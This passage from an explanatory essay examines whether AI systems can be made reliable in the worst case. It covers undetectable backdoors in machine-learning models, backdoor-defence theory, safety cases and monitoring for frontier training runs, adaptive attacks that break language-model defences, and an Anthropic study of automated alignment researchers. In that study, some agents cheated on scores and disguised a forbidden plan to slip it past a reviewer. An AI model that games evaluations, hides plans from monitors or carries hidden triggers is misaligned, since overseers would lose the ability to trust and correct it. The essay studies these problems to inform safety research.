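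The forecast is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a beta test has missed something, and it is much better than reporting zero failures. But an error of a factor of 50 would be serious when estimating whether a catastrophe is likely this decade. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. The forecast fails for a model that misbehaves only in response to one particular cue, because the ten worst test queries would provide no information about the cue and the curve would stay smooth until an input triggered the failure.

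### Backdoors that nobody can find

Verification and extrapolation both depend on a network's internals revealing something about its rare behaviour, and results from cryptography limit how much they can reveal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues imagined a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and hides a backdoor in it that lets the company change the classifier's answer whenever it likes.

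If secure digital signatures exist, the company can do this to any classifier. The altered version behaves differently only on inputs that carry a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the company's secret key. A client who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the unaltered version. This is similar to Christiano's example of a model that behaves differently only when given the factors of RSA-2048.

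A client who could read the code might notice the part that checks signatures. For some simple kinds of network, however, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that stay hidden even from a client who sees every weight and all the training data. The company hides them in the random numbers used to start training. This result assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, as cryptographers believe. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored network from a robust one, even though a small change to any input can alter its answer. The paper also describes a way to neutralise some backdoors without finding them, by running the model on noisy versions of each input, much as in randomised smoothing.

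These backdoors need a skilled saboteur, and nothing suggests that ordinary training would produce one by accident. They show that a method which works on every possible network is too much to ask for. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied how much less would be enough, using a game with two players:

1. An attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen input, the trigger. The attacker alters the function so that it behaves differently on the trigger but the same almost everywhere else.
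2. A defender receives a function and an input, and has to decide whether the function has a backdoor that this input triggers.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random, so the attacker can't choose one that depends on a secret. The defender also only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, which is easier than finding it in advance.

With unlimited computation, the defender can win if the class of possible functions is simple enough, as measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With limited computation, the defender can still win whenever the class is efficiently learnable. Suppose the altered function differs from the original on one input in a million. The defender evaluates it on 10,000 random inputs and trains a new function on the results. There is only a 1% chance that at least one of those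 results is wrong, so the new function will probably match the original on the trigger, and the defender can detect the backdoor by checking whether the new and altered functions disagree there.

The four researchers proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, which covers roughly everything that a practical network can compute. The proof assumes that programmers can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Under that assumption, an efficient defence has to use something more specific about the network, such as the fact that gradient descent produced it. Christiano tries to use this fact when he argues that hidden treachery must be connected to machinery active in training, but his argument is informal.

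### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Other industries that can't prove safety outright write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This claim is weaker than Christiano's no-catastrophe condition because it is limited to acceptable safety in a given context.

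The standard can still be demanding. Aviation regulators generally expect failures that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or over 300,000 years, by the 3/n rule. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the measured failure rates of parts and reasons to believe that the parts fail independently. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network.

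OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

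The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by the journalist 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, says that a colleague from outside the training team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case. Each senior reviewer can then veto the run. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and a new problem that could invalidate the safety case triggers plans to pause every affected run. Monitors must catch a high proportion of the known kinds of misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment.

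The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought full implementation would be far better than existing practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries was the reliance on lists of risks, which can't include failures that nobody has thought of. Worst-case guarantees are meant to cover those failures too.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on isolating models from the internet and watching what they do. At each stage of development, it evaluates whether its layers of protection are together sufficient for the model's abilities and access, but it does not claim that the model itself would never cause a catastrophe.

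Outside assessors have begun to examine parts of this argument. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

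How much the record of internal use is worth depends on how reliably the monitors detect subversion. Suppose models complete ten million tasks inside the company and the monitors report no attempts at subversion. If the monitors catch every attempt, the 3/n rule puts the rate of attempts below about one in 3.3 million. If they catch a share r of attempts, the bound becomes 3/(rn), which is about one in 330,000 at r = 0.1. If nobody knows r, the clean record sets no bound. OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

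## Whether mainstream machine learning took up the problem

The reduction was appealing partly because people who already studied adversarial examples could help with reliability without first learning a new field. Over a decade, machine-learning researchers have written tens of thousands of papers on robustness and safety, but most of the robustness work has addressed a much easier problem than the one Christiano posed.

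### Three research agendas

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and four colleagues, including Christiano, set out five problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately. They thought discussions of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative and imprecise, so they wrote about accidents involving an office-cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. If it experiments with ways of mopping, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

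One of the five problems was robustness to distributional shift. A robot that learned its habits in offices might be dangerous in a factory, and Amodei and colleagues worried especially about bad decisions that nobody would notice or predict. As a formula, the aim is to keep this small:

E over x from q of [loss(x)]

Here q is the distribution of inputs the system receives after deployment, which may be very different from its training distribution. This is still an average, so a single disaster among many successes hardly affects it.

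Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder of AI-safety research, published an undated list of topics for applicants to its AI fellowship. Many of the topics fell under reward learning, reliability or interpretability. Christiano's three problems from 2017 included the first two, but his third was amplification, the one that almost nobody in machine learning was working on. The list defines the goal of reliability as making systems perform as desired on inputs outside their training distribution or generated by an adversary. It sets no limit on what the adversary may do, so this goal is closer to the worst case than the 2016 agenda was. But the goal also includes good performance in general, whereas Christiano was willing to accept benign failures.

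In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues treated robustness and alignment as separate problems. Alignment meant building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Robustness meant withstanding adversaries, unusual situations and "Black Swans", extreme events outside anyone's past experience. In their everyday example, a self-driving car has to obey a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but not one on a shirt, on the side of a bus or upside down in a traffic officer's hand.

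This agenda comes close to Christiano's concerns in several places. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to study "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight but books one to the wrong city. They also urged the field not to concentrate on tiny changes to images, because someone writing malware needs it to get past the detector and has no reason to make it nearly identical to a harmless program. They placed hidden triggers that make a model misbehave under a different heading, monitoring. They wanted systems to be "unusually robust" and encouraged work on certificates, but like the two earlier agendas, theirs did not aim to eliminate catastrophic failures entirely.

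### How many researchers responded

Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the 2021 agenda, kept a list of every paper he could find on adversarial examples. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, it had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. A group at the university has continued the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's choices, and by 1 September 2026 it had added 2,806 papers, about a fifth as many as the original list contained.

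The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research publications, separately counts English-language articles on adversarial machine learning and on AI safety. The first row below is calculated from the countries' shares, and the other rows come from ETO's pages on the two topics.

| 2019–2024 | Adversarial machine learning | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | about 33,000 | about 56,000 |
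| With a Chinese organisation | 8,984 (27%) | 6,772 (12%) |
| With a US organisation | 6,064 (18%) | 11,829 (21%) |
| Growth in China | 105% | 365% |
| Growth in the US | −9% | 66% |

American researchers published slightly less on adversarial machine learning at the end of the period than at the start, but two thirds more on safety. Nine of the ten organisations with the most articles on adversarial machine learning are in China.

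ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at only about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023. Even that share includes a lot of work that has little to do with this dispute, since ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the main clusters. For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024.

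Safety research has grown faster at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In one count, a language model used titles and abstracts to classify 2,328 of the 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 onwards as AI safety, on a narrower definition than ETO's. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known link to a safety organisation or one of its funders, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026. The count will have missed some links, but most of the growth evidently came from researchers outside the organisations that had been calling for help.

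Something like this increase would follow from the recruitment argument, but the timing suggests another cause. The increase was especially large between 2023 and 2024, long after the first agenda and soon after chatbots became popular. Many researchers may have started working on safety because they had begun working on language models.

The choice of topics fits the argument better, since problems that the field already recognised attracted more work. Adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research at these conferences from 2020 to 2022, and it accounts for 298 papers over the whole period. Red-teaming, which tries to provoke bad behaviour in models, accounts for another 286. Scalable oversight, which includes amplification, has 164, and agent foundations has 27. But these figures understate the amount of work in the less familiar areas, whose researchers often publish on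 forums and in workshops.

### Toy games and moving targets

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and three other researchers complained that much of the work on adversarial examples had an unclear purpose even as security research. They argued that papers proposing defences had mostly studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, so they don't need a change that people can't see.

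A defence can reduce a classifier's errors on slightly altered pictures and still make matters worse. Suppose, for example, that it cuts those errors from 60% to 30% but raises errors on ordinary pictures from 5% to 10%. An attacker who can submit any picture can try ordinary ones, and now needs about ten attempts instead of twenty to find an error.

Gilmer et al. wanted researchers to state what a plausible attacker could do and what limits the attacker would face. This advice is good for protecting a spam filter but helps less with alignment, because nobody can list everything that a future system will encounter. Christiano's condition covers every input for that reason, so security research can become more realistic without getting closer to meeting it.

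By 2025 the field had largely moved on to language models. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued that researchers had made slow progress even on making models robust to small changes to images, and that the new problems were less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They warned that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress.

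Success is harder to define for attacks on language models than for attacks on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, an attack succeeds if it makes the network misclassify a picture of a cat. With a language model, someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and two reviewers may disagree about a vague set of instructions that anyone could find in a library. If another model makes the decision, an apparent success may only mean that the attack fooled that model. These difficulties bring the field closer to the problem Christiano posed, in which the inputs are unrestricted and the overseer can make mistakes. As the field has become more relevant to alignment, its progress has become harder to measure.

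Some safety benchmarks measure little besides general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues combined each model's results on general tests into one capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmark results followed that score across models. Many followed it closely, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one without doing any safety work. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, was among the exceptions.

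A benchmark can still be useful despite a close correlation, because a self-driving car that recognises more stop signs is safer. But developers will improve the score anyway as they build better models, so recruiting safety researchers to work on it adds little. By this standard, work on deliberate attacks was a better use of recruits than many other topics labelled as safety.

### What alignment researchers took over

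Robustness research's clearest legacy is the rule that defences should be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) called such attacks the "de facto standard" for evaluation, then defeated thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried to meet that standard.

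Redwood relied on the same rule when it said that testing a new model on old attacks proves little, and Anthropic followed it by inviting the public to attack its classifiers. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied it to twelve defences for language models. Most of the inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The field had become better at showing that a defence fails than at building one that works. Knowing which defences fail still helps alignment researchers, who might otherwise trust them.

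Reward learning influenced training methods more than work on reliability did. According to AISI, AI companies usually make language models safer by fine-tuning them on human preferences, an approach Christiano included among his research problems in 2017. Laboratories also train on examples from red-teaming, but no method from the image benchmarks has become equally standard.

People disagree about how much this academic work is worth. Gavin Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that academics do a large part of the useful work, even if much of what they publish is only loosely related to AI safety. The estimate depends almost entirely on how heavily one discounts the loosely related papers. If one in 100 of ETO's 56,000 safety articles helps with alignment, 560 are useful, but if only one in 10,000 does, five or six are. Shah's doubts about existing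 robustness research would justify a heavy discount. The people who compiled the conference count concluded that the field now needs better and more relevant work more than it needs more papers.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 for a kind of experiment that robustness benchmarks leave out. She wanted researchers to take models that may already know more than the people training them, for example about medicine, and get them to give the best advice they can. This is hard mainly because the trainers can't tell which advice is best. On an image benchmark, somebody knows the right label from the start, so researchers could reach a perfect score without learning how to supervise a system that knows more than they do.

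### Asking other fields

The UK's AI Security Institute has applied the recruitment strategy well beyond robustness research. It launched the Alignment Project, an international grant programme, in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The total had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

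UK AISI divided its agenda by discipline, and *Our priority research areas* advises readers to go straight to the questions for their own field. An economist or a learning theorist can therefore find a suitable problem without studying the history of alignment.

The questions for learning theorists include Christiano's problem in nearly its original form. AISI notes that online training, in which a model keeps learning from new cases, gives only an average-case bound, so individual errors can still occur. It asks whether developers could apply similar techniques to a system's proposed actions before it carries them out. AISI also asks about prover-estimator debate, a training scheme in which one AI breaks an argument into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. In theory, this scheme produces honest answers in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.001, a million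 answers may include 1,000 dishonest ones, and AISI asks how to limit what a system can do in those cases. It also asks theorists to work out the greatest harm a system's mistakes could cause, given an adversary's power.

These questions make it harder for newcomers to keep pursuing their old goals. A theorist who answers one of the questions has worked on high-stakes reliability, whether or not they care about alignment.

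The institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Ganguli also helped measure how many strange images a robust classifier labels as cats.

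The average grant was about £450,000. More than nine in ten applicants received nothing, though that doesn't show how many of their projects deserved money. UK AISI first said it would open another round in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme that year is unlikely, although other academic grants should follow. The first projects are too recent to show whether newcomers from economics or physics can answer the questions.

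### Giving defined problems to AI researchers

If someone can define a problem well enough to give it to an outsider, they may be able to give it to an AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, a team of AI agents tried to improve a small open model with between about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters:

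1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and one another's results. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
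5. A separate program scored the result, and the agent began again, for up to 48 hours.

On each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a result from 0.4 to 0.7 closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls sharply if a method makes little progress on any one benchmark. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

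Anthropic's summary reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and usually reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool. These improvements are unlikely to be the disguised capability gains that *Safetywashing* warned about, because each comparison used the same model before and after a short training run.

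To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%.

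The comparison was uneven, however. The researchers submitted one design and never saw it run, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150, so luck could have raised it. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. An error that large can't explain a difference between 85% and 20%, but it matters more when comparing the best methods. On deception, Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%. Chen and colleagues think people could choose the benchmarks and refine promising methods while agents do the search, and they don't treat the result as a direct contest.

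Running five agents on that search for 48 hours costs $960 at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips used for training. Eight hours of a person's time costs $1,200 at $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference in 30 runs.

The agents still depended heavily on human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from one run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, down from 29.4%. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that papers by earlier recruits may become more useful once agents can try hundreds of variations on them.

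A further test was closer to how a laboratory might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of 2,400 training examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents in this test were optimising for the Petri audit, so it was no longer an independent check. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

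A second monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance. Other agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents were not trying hard to hide the cheating, and their written reasoning often revealed it.

The study's title on Anthropic's alignment blog is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. This restriction matters because the agents could see from the benchmarks when they were making progress. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of tasks that people find hard to judge. On such tasks, even agents that aren't sabotaging the work could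 produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that was not aligned.

The scores are also far from the reliability that Christiano wanted. Closing 85% of a gap leaves 15% of it open, even on tests where the failure is common enough to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if a failure is new or very rare, there may be no benchmark for it and therefore no score for the agents to improve. They suggest developing estimates of very small risks that are accurate enough for agents to train against.
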